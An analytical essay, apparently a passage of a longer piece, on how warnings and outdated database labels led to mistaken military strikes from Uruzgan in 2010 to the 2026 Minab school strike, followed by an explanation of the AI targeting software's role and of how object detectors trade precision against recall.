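| 0537 | Sensor operator, inside the cockpit | "Maybe a teenager", but nobody there had looked that short |
| 0538 | Screeners to the crew | Two children at the SUV |
| 0538 | Pilot to the JTAC | "Two possible children", along with a "possible rifle" |
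| About 0620 | Sensor operator, told of an adolescent | "Teenagers can fight" |
| 0738 | Pilot to the JTAC | 21 military-age males, no females, two possible children |
| 0738 | JTAC to the pilot | Teenagers or toddlers? |
| 0739 | Pilot to the JTAC | "Potential adolescents", probably in their early teens |
| 0740 | JTAC to the pilot | A 12- or 13-year-old with a weapon "is just as dangerous" |

The pilot did not think he was distorting anything. He told McHale that if the crew was unsure of something the screeners had called, it would pass the call on as a "possible". But the JTAC had no way of knowing whose doubt that word expressed. The screeners had called the rifle "possible" and had simply called the children children. By the time both reports reached Khod, they sounded equally uncertain. (There is some doubt about the original wording. An intelligence sergeant read the screeners' messages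 into McHale's record without any qualifier, but later maintained that everything had been "possible" before the strike.)

The JTAC did hear a weakened version of the screeners' report of children, so CNA's account that the troops never learned of it is not quite right. He also replied to it. His question about toddlers was sensible, and the ground force commander told McHale that the Afghan forces working with the team included fighters as young as 12. But nobody had seen this particular child holding a weapon. The sensor operator also estimated the age himself, and the pilot passed it on before the screeners agreed and then revised their count to one adolescent.

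The exchange also meant that the most useful evidence in the report was lost. The child's presence suggested that the adults were not fighters, because a group of travelling families is far more likely than a raiding party to include children. The crew did discuss the question of proportionality that a child in a target area raises. But once they and the JTAC had agreed to think of the child as a young fighter, they no longer had that reason to doubt the target.

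At 0540 the screeners wrote that a man had helped a child into the back of the SUV. A minute later the pilot told the JTAC that he had seen the "potential use of human shields", because the crew thought someone had been thrown into the back of the pickup. Gregory can't establish whether the crew and the screeners were describing the same moment.

In Florida, the officer in charge had doubled the number of people at every position. More screeners could keep better track of several dozen people getting in and out of vehicles, but they were still watching one drone's feed, so adding them did not widen the view.

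The crew's attitude to the screeners depended on what the screeners reported. After the call about children, the pilot complained that they were quick to report kids and slow to report a rifle. After the screeners reported another weapon, he said that he would make a radio call, look at the chat and find that they "will have said the same thing". The screeners were supposed to make the expert judgement and the crew to pass it on, but, as Geographical Imaginations points out, the crew made the judgement first and used the screeners to confirm it. The passengers had no rifles, so when the crew and screeners agreed that they saw one, both had misread the same picture.

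### Driving away

By 0640 the vehicles had turned west along a ridge instead of continuing south towards Khod. The JTAC said at 0708 that they were either trying to flank his position or avoiding contact, and the pilot replied that he could not yet tell which.

The lead screener had been plotting the route on a digital map. Two minutes later, after discussing it with a colleague, the screener wrote to the crew that the vehicles appeared to be evading. The mission intelligence coordinator answered that they might be flanking and that it was too soon to tell. The screener replied that they were "too far away from blue forces to be flanking". The vehicles had passed every road that led around to the American position.

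Nobody passed that assessment on beyond the cockpit. At 0719 the coordinator suggested to the crew that the people in the vehicles might have been spooked and called off their attack, but did not mention that the screeners thought they were leaving. The suggestion still assumed that the people had been planning an attack, and the coordinator dropped it when the pilot thought he saw a turn to the south. The pilot later told McHale's team that continuing to treat the movement as possible flanking was "the most conservative call", because it protected the troops on the ground. One of his questioners, a former brigade commander, had thought a conservative call meant not firing.

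Other reports became more alarming as people passed them on. At 0536, the same minute as the first report of a child, an officer in Kandahar logged the ground commander's message that the drone had positively identified 43 to 55 people carrying weapons. By then the crew had reported only one possible rifle. The officer made no further entry for two hours.

At about 0545 the ground commander requested helicopters by declaring an "AirTIC", an informal term for troops who expect a fight. The request reached the helicopter crews as an ordinary TIC, or "troops in contact", which meant that Americans were already fighting. On the way, one crew radioed that the enemy had trucks with heavy weapons. Nobody had identified a heavy weapon in the vehicles, and the only earlier report of heavy weapons was about other fighters, to the south.

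The last chance to stop the strike was in Kandahar, soon after 0800. Captain Brad Cowan, a military lawyer, looked at the video and the chat logs, asked how far the vehicles were from the troops, and was told 12.8 km in a straight line. He advised that he had seen no hostile act or intent. Contrary to the crew, he concluded that the child must be quite young, because a screener had been able to recognise them as a child in such a poor picture. His commander decided to have other helicopters stop and search the vehicles.

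The ground commander at Khod knew nothing of this. He believed that his force was being surrounded and that the vehicles could reach him in 15 to 20 minutes. They would have had to average at least 38 km/h, even in a straight line, and for much of the night they had rarely exceeded 16 km/h on those dirt roads. One of the helicopter pilots thought the journey would take about three hours. The commander told McHale that he had informed Kandahar between 0820 and 0830 that he was going to clear the helicopters to attack. The officer on duty there said he would have stopped the attack. McHale could not settle the matter, because the available copies of the ground commander's reports end at 0650.

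At about 0846, two Kiowa scout helicopters fired missiles and rockets at the three vehicles. The drone did not fire. The helicopter crews stopped shooting when they noticed brightly coloured clothing, a sign that women were present.

The death toll is disputed. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 people killed and 12 injured. Stars and Stripes reported that the Afghan cabinet counted 27 dead, including four women and a child, while the American inquiry listed 23 men. Holder attributes the figure of 23 to village elders and says American investigators identified only 15 or 16 of the dead. A woman and three children were among the wounded, so the screeners had been right to report children but wrong to report that there were no women.

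### Conduct, a shared story, or the rules

McHale put much of the blame on the drone crew. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* quotes his findings that the crew's reporting was "inaccurate and unprofessional" and that it had "ignored or downplayed" signs that the convoy was not an attacking force. He also criticised two command posts for failing to analyse the information they had. General Stanley McChrystal, the NATO commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four senior officers and admonished two junior ones.

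Poor conduct is a good explanation for the pilot's failure to relay the message about evading, which would have taken one sentence. An analyst in Florida told McHale that the crew's "desire to engage targets" got in the way of its assessments. The transcript supports this, as the sensor operator called one vehicle a "sweet" target.

McHale also thought that passing on the screeners' assessments could have prevented the strike. That is plausible for the assessment about evading, but less so for the report of children, since the JTAC did hear about the children and was unmoved. The JTAC had also decided that the vehicles were "bad" before the Predator arrived, so better information from the crew might not have changed his mind.

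The Air Force resisted the emphasis on its crew. Its public statement attributed the failures to both ground and air units (US Air Force, 2010). Robert Otto, who led the service's inquiry, found that the pilot had "acted responsibly" by sending only positions and directions and leaving the ground commander to decide what they meant. This defence is weak because the pilot had offered an interpretation, "definite tactical movement", in his first report, and because a commander can't weigh an expert opinion he doesn't know exists.

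Gregory attributes the error to the whole network. He argues that people in Nevada, in Khod and in the aircraft overhead built a story of an approaching Taliban force, each treating the others' inferences as new information. The Afghan troops at Khod said that nobody drove down from there at night with their lights on, the gunship's crew talked of tactical manoeuvring, and the drone crew suggested there were hidden guns. This explains how a precaution became an emergency and how heavy weapons entered the story without anyone having seen them, which McHale's emphasis on one crew can't explain.

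But the story did not convince Cowan, who was watching the same video. Having missed the night's radio talk doesn't seem enough to explain his doubt, because Colonel Gus Benton also came to the operation late, at another headquarters in Bagram, and wanted an immediate strike. Benton thought the vehicles were closing in on Khod and missed the symbol on the video that showed their direction. So Gregory's account describes how the error spread but is not much help in predicting who will resist it, and it would fit nearly any mistake that several people make together.

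Holder starts from the JTAC's remark about getting "enough to engage". The rules of engagement allowed a strike in self-defence if the vehicles showed hostile intent, and in practice everyone looked for three signs of it: weapons, men of fighting age, and movement that could count as an attack. The people involved then worked to satisfy these conditions. Holder argues that the question of whether the strike was allowed displaced the question of who was in the vehicles, though he does not accuse anyone of knowingly targeting civilians. The transcript supports his argument, because even when the crew considered that the vehicles might be leaving, it still took the passengers for fighters.

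The loose definition of a threat in the rules of engagement contributed to the mistake. An "imminent" threat did not have to be immediate, so a vehicle driving away could still count as a threat for as long as someone thought it might turn round. McHale found that the strike was within the rules of engagement, although it violated the intent of McChrystal's directive on avoiding civilian casualties.

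Holder acknowledges that this is a single case and that there is no comparable transcript. The argument also doesn't explain why the JTAC thought the vehicles were hostile. Cowan, whose job was to apply the rules, complicates the argument because he used them as grounds for stopping the vehicles instead of destroying them. He was not entirely consistent, since he also told McHale's team that the vehicles had met the definition of an imminent threat all along. The rules seem to have done the most harm when people who already wanted to strike used them as a checklist.

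Holder best explains what the crew looked for and why it never looked for anything else. What happened to the two reports has a simpler explanation, which is that the screeners could reach the JTAC only through people who disagreed with them. Those people could soften or omit a warning without the JTAC finding out. If this explanation is right, warnings should also be lost when the crew behaves well and nobody needs an excuse to fire.

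### Sangin, April 2011

On 6 April 2011, a Predator drone strike killed Staff Sergeant Jeremy Smith and Navy medic Benjamin Rast near Sangin in southern Afghanistan. The Los Angeles Times article *Multiple missteps led to drone killing U.S. troops in Afghanistan* is based on interviews and an unpublished 381-page report by Marine Colonel Randy Newman, which the newspaper obtained with most of the names removed.

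Insurgents had ambushed a Marine patrol on a road. At 8:41 am the drone's pilot saw muzzle flashes from three figures lying in a poppy field, and within 31 seconds officers at the Marines' base told him to prepare to fire. An analyst in Indiana who was watching the same video typed that there were "3 friendlies" in view and that they were shooting west, away from the Marines on the road. He then wrote "Disregard", then "Not friendlies", then that he was "unable to discern" who they were, though he remained certain about the direction of fire.

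The analyst's messages went to a mission intelligence coordinator in California and a trainee under the coordinator's supervision. Both thought that the men were shooting east, at the patrol. The trainee asked the analyst to check again but did not tell the drone crew, so the pilot never knew about the disagreement. The analyst could not hear the radio traffic, from which he would have learned that a strike was imminent. The Marines authorised the missile at 8:49.

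The analyst's view was harder to relay here than in Uruzgan, because he had changed his mind within moments. The coordinator could reasonably have decided to get a settled answer before interrupting a crew in the middle of a firefight. But the analyst had remained sure that the men were firing away from the patrol, and this was the most useful part of his assessment. Hearing it, even with the caveat that the analyst could not identify the men, would have given the pilot a reason to look at the flashes again. When the pilot later watched the recording, he saw that the analyst was right and could not understand how he had seen "exactly the opposite".

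Newman put much of the blame on the patrol's lieutenant, who had reported that his men were within 50 yards of the road when some were more than 200 yards away. Given that report, the officers at the base had good reason to think that the figures in the field were not Marines, and the analyst's message might not have changed their minds. Newman also thought that the analysts should have raised their concerns more forcefully. They answered that they had been trained not to intervene when American troops were in danger unless they saw women and children or signs of a war crime. The battalion had also recently changed its procedures to prevent delays caused by the "injection of comments" from analysts.

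In both the Uruzgan and Sangin strikes, someone between the analyst and the people who had to decide looked at the same picture as the analyst, disagreed with him, and kept the disagreement from them. McHale's and Holder's explanations of Uruzgan explain little about Sangin, where the pilot did not dismiss a warning and the Marines were under real fire, so they had no need to search for a justification.

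### Deir ez-Zor, September 2016

On 17 September 2016, American, British, Danish and Australian aircraft bombed Syrian government troops near Deir ez-Zor after mistaking them for ISIS fighters. Most of the investigation is classified, but the US military published a redacted summary, and Brigadier General Richard Coe, who led the investigation, briefed reporters. His team interviewed more than 70 people, according to Pellerin's *U.S. Air Forces Central Command Completes Dayr Az Zawr Investigation*.

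Drones had been watching since the day before. Staff at the coalition's air operations centre in Qatar decided early on that a vehicle they were following belonged to ISIS. When it met armed men who were friendly to its occupants and wore no recognisable uniforms, the staff decided that the men were ISIS too. Coe named confirmation bias among the causes. U.S. Central Command's *U.S Air Forces Central Command completes Dayr Az Zawr investigation* (2016) adds that there were "missed opportunities" for people on duty to tell decision-makers about contrary evidence.

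One analyst did voice doubt after seeing a tank in the video, typing into a chat room that what they were looking at "can't possibly be ISIL" (another name for ISIS). According to Air Force Times (2016), nobody passed the warning up to the final decision-makers. Coe defended the people who discounted it, because others at the centre had recently seen ISIS capture a Syrian army tank in the same area. It was reasonable to question what the tank proved, but that was a poor reason to keep the objection from the person in charge, who could have weighed both facts and asked what else had made the analyst so sure.

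*The 'Mistaken' US Airstrike on Syrian Troops* (Porter, 2016) finds other warnings in the published summary. The Air Force's regional intelligence station had raised "concerns" about the identification, but these never reached the commander of the operations centre or his staff. A map available at the centre contradicted the one that the targeting staff were using, and they said they had not known about it. Half an hour before the strike, someone called in a "possible flag" at one of the positions, which mattered because the absence of flags had been part of the case for identifying them as ISIS. According to the summary, as quoted in Airwars' *Coalition admits four key allies killed at least 15 Syrian troops* (2016), the call went unacknowledged because of "task saturation and target fixation".

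The staff had longer to decide than the Marines at Sangin, but it is not clear who was supposed to use that time to check the identification. They had begun a deliberate strike and then switched to the dynamic procedure. In a dynamic strike, Coe said, staff are meant to work harder to consider other interpretations as events unfold. Because the staff mixed the two procedures, they did not complete the checks for either. According to the summary, it was also "unclear" who had the authority to choose between the procedures.

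Even after the bombing began, the coalition was slow to learn of its mistake. It had told Russia, Syria's ally, about the strike in advance but had given the wrong location. When Russian officers realised the mistake and rang a hotline, their usual American contact was not there, and they would not give the message to the colonel who answered. The delay lasted 27 minutes, during which the aircraft carried out 15 of the 37 strikes. Coe's team could confirm 15 deaths from video, while the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, put the number at more than 80.

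Porter thinks so many irregularities point to a deliberate attack, and notes that the Pentagon had opposed a plan to cooperate with Russia that was due to follow a ceasefire. Coe found no intent to hit Syrian forces and no misconduct. Most of the file is classified, so outsiders can't rule out Porter's theory, and nobody has publicly explained how the Russians came to be given the wrong location. But the unheeded warnings are weak evidence of intent, because a correct observation also failed to reach the pilot at Sangin, where the men in the picture were American.

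## When the wrong label comes from an old database

The people who approve a planned strike may never see live video of the target. They rely mainly on an entry in a target database, which an analyst may have written ten years earlier. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern town of Minab. Officials who described an unpublished American inquiry to reporters said that US records still listed the building as a military site, even though an American analyst had noticed in 2019 that it was a school.

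### From a building to a strike list

When an analyst finds a site in satellite pictures, intercepted messages or other reports, they create a database entry with its coordinates and its function, such as "naval base". The US military's official database for these entries is the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which the Defense Intelligence Agency oversees. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. An automated replacement called MARS is years behind schedule.

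When a military command plans a campaign, its target developers pick the database entries that matter to it. They write up what each site does for the enemy, choose the points to aim at and estimate the harm to the surroundings. JP 3-60, the manual on joint targeting, then provides for two reviews. *Vetting* checks whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate, and *validation* checks whether hitting the target would serve the commander's aims and comply with the law of war. Staff also compare the target with a no-strike list of protected places such as schools, hospitals and embassies. Targets that pass go on the command's target list. Planners choose and rank strikes from that list, and a commander approves them.

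Few of these steps can expose a wrong label. Validation usually starts from the label, so a school listed as a naval base passes. The no-strike list helps only if someone has put the building on it. The remaining steps are vetting, which is optional according to The Decoder, and *revalidation*, which means checking that a stored entry is still true before using it. Even revalidation can miss the error if an analyst confirms only that a building still stands at the recorded coordinates, without checking what it is used for. The entry may then carry a recent review date that makes it look reliable.

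### How quickly labels go out of date

Suppose that 3 percent of the sites in a database change their use each year. This rate is invented, since no public figure exists. Each year 97 percent of the labels that were still correct stay correct, so the share that has gone wrong after *t* years is

1 − 0.97^t.

At 3 percent a year, the share is about 19 percent after seven years (1 − 0.97^7), 26 percent after ten, and 46 percent after twenty. In the mid-2010s, American target data on Syria was sometimes 10 or 20 years old, according to The Decoder.

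Frequent checks would keep the share of wrong labels low. If analysts rechecked every site once a year, spread the checks evenly over the year, and caught every change, about 1.5 percent of labels would be wrong on an average day. With checks every seven years, about 10 percent would be wrong.

Sites change use at different rates. An airfield tends to stay an airfield, while an office block or a building on the edge of a base can easily pass to someone else. Many changes do not affect whether a site is a military target, as when a barracks becomes a weapons store. The dangerous change is from military to civilian use. Analysts have trouble noticing it because they look for military activity and so have less reason to recheck a site where that activity has stopped.

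The entries on a strike list may also be older than the average entry in the database. Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*, a reprint of a New York Times report, says that Iran's navy had not historically been a top priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea. When President Trump made the navy a main target of the war, planners needed entries that analysts had had little reason to maintain.

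### A school in a former part of the base

The Shajareh Tayyebeh ("Good Tree") school in Minab once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, an Associated Press (AP) investigation from the summer of 2026, found that the building had been fenced off and converted into a school more than a decade before the strike, though it still lay within the same outer wall as the base. The school was one of more than 30 with that name, set up for families with close ties to the Guard or other state institutions. Some pupils were children of officers at the base and others came from the town, but neither these ties nor the building's history and location made the school a military target.

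The changes were visible in satellite pictures. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) summarises CNN's reporting on the pictures, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reprinted a Washington Post report that also dates the changes. Erfan (2026) relays Bloomberg's findings in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children*, a partisan newsletter article whose headline goes beyond what its text supports.

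| Year | What changed or became visible | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building and the base are still one compound | The New Arab |
| 2016 | A fence divides them, and the school has its own entrance | The New Arab |
| 2017 | The dividing walls are complete and a play area is visible | Erfan; The Philadelphia Inquirer |
| 2018 | Pictures show brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings | Erfan |
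| 2019 | An American analyst records the change of use | The Decoder |

The playground markings and separate gate to the street were stronger evidence than the clues in Kabul, because very few naval facilities have both, while many harmless drivers carry jugs.

### 28 February 2026

The war began on a Saturday, a school day in Iran. Bombs started falling on Tehran at about 9:40 a.m. According to Amnesty International UK, school staff in Minab began phoning parents at around 10:00 to ask them to collect their children, about 15 minutes before the government closed schools nationwide. Many children were still at school when the missiles struck.

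Accounts differ on when that was. The provincial governor said 10:45. Airwars (2026), a London-based group that documents civilian casualties, quotes a teacher, Fooziyeh Zakeri, who was in the schoolyard and said the first missile hit at about 11:16. An Iranian news site gave the time as 11:20, and the first social media posts appeared shortly after 11:30. Zakeri's time is more likely than the governor's, because she was there and her account fits the timing of the posts.

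Zakeri said that the first missile hit the school steps and the second hit the building less than a minute later. An 11-year-old survivor remembered only a few seconds between them. But a Red Crescent doctor said that after the first explosion, staff moved a group of pupils to the prayer room and phoned their parents before the second missile hit that part of the school. That would have taken more than a minute, so if the doctor's sequence is right, the two survivors misjudged the gap, which is easy to do in such circumstances. The accounts agree that a second missile killed children who had survived the first.

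The time between the two hits matters because it determines whether anyone could have prevented the second. The crew in East Mosul at least had live video of the ruins between the hits. At Minab, the short interval survivors describe suggests that planners had assigned both missiles before launch. If so, nobody had a realistic chance to see what the first missile hit and divert the second. Almost any check that could have saved the school had to happen before launch.

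The number of missiles that hit the school itself is uncertain. A UN fact-finding mission counted two, an Iranian education official spoke of three attacks, and Just Security describes three missiles striking the compound. The AP found damage to at least five buildings in the compound but could not verify how many weapons had hit the school.

The death counts also differ. Iranian state media settled on 168, which the AP reported as 168 people and CNN as 168 children plus 14 adults. In April, the local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars has since identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and gives 168 as its upper limit. Its count is the best available because it matches individual names to independent sources. The total is also unlikely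 to be propaganda, since the Iranian prosecutor had no obvious reason to lower it.

### Was the school the intended target?

A missile strike on a school is a misidentification only if someone aimed at the building, not if the missile went astray. The UN mission, a panel of independent experts appointed by the UN Human Rights Council, published its conclusions in September 2026. *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026), an AP report in The Korea Times, quotes the mission's finding that the school building "was the intended point of impact". The mission rejected the idea that a stray missile or the attack on the base next door caused the damage.

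The mission also found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026) quotes it as saying that the US had acted with "the requisite mental element of recklessness" and that the failure to identify the school went "beyond mere negligence". The mission did not conclude that anyone had knowingly bombed a school. Press accounts differ on the exact offence. The Korea Times quotes the crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, while EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack".

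The mission interviewed 73 people for its whole report, which also covers repression by Iran's government, and studied satellite images, photographs and video. This is good evidence about where the missiles landed. The mission had weaker evidence about how the school came to be a target, because the US government did not answer its requests for information. The passage that Anzalone quotes on outdated intelligence relies on the conclusions of civil society organisations, which had no access to American targeting records either.

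### How the entry survived

The American findings are still secret, with no sign of a published report as of early December 2026. The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that a preliminary military inquiry had found the United States responsible. A general from outside US Central Command, which ran the campaign, then led a fuller investigation. Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence* (CNN) reports that the general submitted findings to Central Command in April and that the command has held them since. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported a plan to withhold the findings until after the November midterm elections. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said a few days later that they would come out "when the time comes" (RIA Novosti, *Хегсет*, 2026, in Russian). President Trump first blamed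 Iran and in July conceded only that an American mistake was "possible".

Everything known about the cause therefore comes from officials who spoke anonymously, and each news organisation has emphasised a different failure.

The Los Angeles Times and the AP reported that the analyst noticed the school in 2019 and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool that was not linked to the official target database. According to The Decoder, at least two intelligence databases have never been linked to it. A US official told the AP that the finding did not spread widely enough among the agencies and military staffs involved, and that target developers did not know the building was a school.

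In Uruzgan, people who disagreed with the screeners withheld their assessment, but no account of Minab mentions anyone who read the analyst's note and rejected it. The analyst may well have thought that recording the change was enough to correct the label.

Staff also reviewed the Minab building several times without updating the entry, according to The Decoder. The public account does not explain how that happened, which is one of its most important gaps. Out-of-date imagery can't explain the mistake if the pictures were seven years old, as the New York Times reported. They would date from about 2019, when the walls, the separate entrance and the football pitch were already there. In that case, reviewers either looked at a picture of a school and did not recognise it, or did not use the picture to question the label. The seven-year figure may instead refer to the analyst's note, which dates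 from the same year. The label itself was older than the imagery. CNN's reporting implies that the compound entered the database well over ten years before the strike.

Repeating a review is useful only if each reviewer could find something the others missed. Suppose a reviewer who has a recent picture and is asked what the building is for would spot the school 80 percent of the time. If three such reviewers worked independently, all three would miss it less than 1 percent of the time (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008). But if all three only confirmed that the building was still standing, or copied its function from the existing entry, the third review would be no more likely to find the error than the first.

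CNN's account puts more of the blame on commanders. Its sources said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date and needed rechecking. They said senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency", in a rush to have targets ready for the start of the war. The New Arab attributes that explanation to three sources, but Cohen, who works for CNN, attributes it to two. The sources also said bypassing the warnings contributed directly to the strike on the school.

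If this is true, it is the strongest public evidence for the UN mission's charge of recklessness, which generally means going ahead despite a known risk. But it leaves open whether the Minab entry carried its own warning or commanders had only a general notice about old data on Iran. A general notice would have been easier to dismiss because it would not have identified the wrong entries. Even so, at the invented rate of 3 percent a year, about one in four labels would be wrong after ten years, which would be ample reason to check them all.

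Such a check need not have taken long. If an analyst needs half an hour to compare one site with a recent picture, 1,000 sites take 500 hours, or about a week's work for a dozen people. The half-hour is a guess, and a villa would take longer than a school with a football pitch. According to Oman Observer, officers were already expected to update old DIA data with imagery or other data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures for the US government.

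Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether anyone requested the optional vetting. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping it for the first day of a new campaign would be unthinkable. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who once led the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, said that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also said that targeting had withered as a career field during two decades of counterterrorism. That would help explain how Central Command could review its targets without anyone asking what the building was for.

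A US official defended the long delay in publishing the inquiry, telling CNN that the failures went back years and involved several layers of the process. Press accounts are consistent with this. The label was still wrong in 2026 because the tool was not linked, and nobody corrected it before the war because the warnings were bypassed. Staff cuts had also weakened a possible last check, the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the AP that the cuts had stopped the office's work on updating the list, which people there already knew was out of date.

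### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

The United States had already hit a protected building because of old data on 7 May 1999, when an American bomber struck the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia. The strike killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then CIA director, explained the mistake in testimony to the House intelligence committee that July.

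By Tenet's account, the CIA meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. It had the street address but not the coordinates, so an officer estimated the position from the numbering of nearby streets and picked the wrong building. The Chinese embassy had moved there in 1996, but the databases that reviewers used to check for protected sites did not have its new location. An intelligence officer doubted that the building was the arms agency and told colleagues, but the attack went ahead. China has never accepted that the bombing was an accident.

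The Belgrade target's entry gave the correct function but the wrong location, and the Minab entry did the reverse. A check against protected sites could have caught either mistake, but in Belgrade the reviewers' data on embassies was out of date too. A second look at satellite pictures would very likely have helped at Minab but probably not in Belgrade, where Tenet said the pictures showed nothing to mark the building as an embassy. Tenet also told the committee that the upkeep of databases had suffered because intelligence staff were spread thin, and Shanahan said much the same of targeting staff 27 years later.

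### What part did AI play?

Belgrade shows that an old database can lead to a strike on a protected building without any help from AI. At Minab, software may have made the old label more dangerous. The US military used the Maven Smart System, a platform from the company Palantir that combines intelligence data and helps staff choose targets and weapons. It helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

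The first reports played down AI as a cause. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to be responsible and that the strike probably reflected a common human error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with the campaign who blamed human-compiled target lists and changes in the imagery that people had missed. The reports also differ on the role of Claude, the Anthropic language model that the military used within Maven. The Decoder says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while The New York Times says it does not directly create targets but helps identify points of interest for intelligence officers.

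Bloomberg's investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. According to EconoTimes, people involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school as an IRGC facility and that Maven then recommended it for attack. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes. Some staff at Central Command trusted Maven's recommendations too much and, according to Erfan's summary, expected the software to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not flag the Minab entry.

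Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Its statement is compatible with the claim that staff expected Maven to find bad data. If both are true, officers were relying on a check that Palantir did not think it had promised. After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven for re-examining the intelligence behind a target, which suggests that the earlier version did this poorly or not at all.

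Both sides benefit from their own version. Officers who approved the target look better if the software failed, and Palantir looks better if the military's data was at fault. Bloomberg's sources probably knew more than the officials who spoke in March, because they spoke later in the inquiry and had taken part in the review. But their account of what staff expected is harder to verify than whether the label was wrong, and it may reflect the expectations of only a few people.

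The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are also hard to reconcile. CNN's sources said that commanders bypassed warnings about old data, whereas Bloomberg's said that staff waited for a warning that never came. Both could be right if the warnings appeared in a different system from Maven, or if they covered the age of the data in general and Maven did not flag this site. The difference matters for assigning blame, because commanders who override a warning have made a choice, while staff who wrongly believe that software is checking the data may not know they have a choice. In May, *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) still described AI's part in the strike as unclear, and the disagreement can't be resolved without the inquiry's report.

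On 23 October, David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. His assessment, which was not a finding of the inquiry, is probably correct and is consistent with Bloomberg's account, which also described Maven as informing a decision by people. But even if a person made the final decision, that person may not have been able to prevent the strike. If the recommendation and the file behind it both drew on the same old entry, comparing them would have shown no discrepancy. To discover the school, the person would have needed a reason to look outside the file, at a recent picture or the analyst's note from 2019.

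## How automated target recognition works and where it fails

At Minab, people had supplied the label and Maven passed it on. But Maven began in 2017 as software to identify and label people and vehicles in drone video itself. The US military was filming far more than its analysts could watch. *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) gives the example of five people who watched drone feeds all day and still missed a lot.

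Most public figures on how well Project Maven's software works come from the book *Project Maven* (2026) by Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson, so articles that repeat those figures do not confirm one another. Official records are little help because the programme has been exempt from reporters' freedom-of-information requests for years, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026).

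### From labelled pictures to an alert

An *object detector* is a classifier that also marks where each object is in an image. To build one, people draw boxes around the objects in a large set of images and label each box. A single Maven algorithm might need 10,000 accurately labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book. A computer runs the images through a neural network, which is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and compares the network's boxes and labels with the human ones. It then changes the numbers slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this until the error stops shrinking.

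A typical detector then processes each frame of new video in five steps.

1. It generates candidate boxes, often thousands of them, in different places and sizes.
2. For each box and each possible label, it computes a raw number *z* and converts it into a confidence score between 0 and 1, commonly with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−z). A *z* of 2.2, for example, gives a score of 0.90.
3. Several boxes usually cover the same object, so it keeps the one with the highest score and deletes those that largely overlap it.
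4. It deletes every remaining box whose score is below a *threshold* that someone has set.
5. It displays what is left on the analyst's screen. In the demonstration that won Maven its approval, each alert was a white dot.

A detector can assign only the labels in its training images. If something unfamiliar scores above the threshold for one of them, the detector assigns that label. Early Maven software, for example, labelled clouds as flying school buses.

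### Precision and recall

A detector can produce false alerts or miss real objects, and a single "accuracy" figure may not show which it does. *Precision* is the share of its alerts that are correct, and *recall* is the share of real objects that it finds. In an invented example, a drone films an area containing 100 vehicles, and the operators try three thresholds on the same footage.

| Threshold | Correct alerts | False alerts | Vehicles missed | Precision | Recall |
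|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 90 | 210 | 10 | 30% | 90% |
| 0.6 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 50% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 80% | 40% |

At a threshold of 0.3, the detector finds nearly every vehicle, but analysts have to dismiss 210 false alerts. At 0.9, they can trust most alerts but get none for 60 of the vehicles. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a better detector or a better image.

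The right alert threshold depends on what the crew is using the alert for. A false alert can start a chain of misreadings when the crew is looking for something to attack. But when the crew is checking that nobody else is near the target, missing a person is the worse mistake, so a low threshold is safer even though it produces many false alerts.

Precision also depends on the base rate. If the same detector searches similar ground with 10 vehicles instead of 100, then at a threshold of 0.3 it finds 9 of them and still produces about 210 false alerts. Recall stays at 90 percent, but precision falls from 30 percent to 4 percent. A precision figure measured at a crowded tank park is therefore a poor guide to precision in a search of open countryside.

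### Confidently wrong

A detector also performs worse when new images differ from its training images, for example in terrain, season, camera or angle. Engineers call this difference *distribution shift*.

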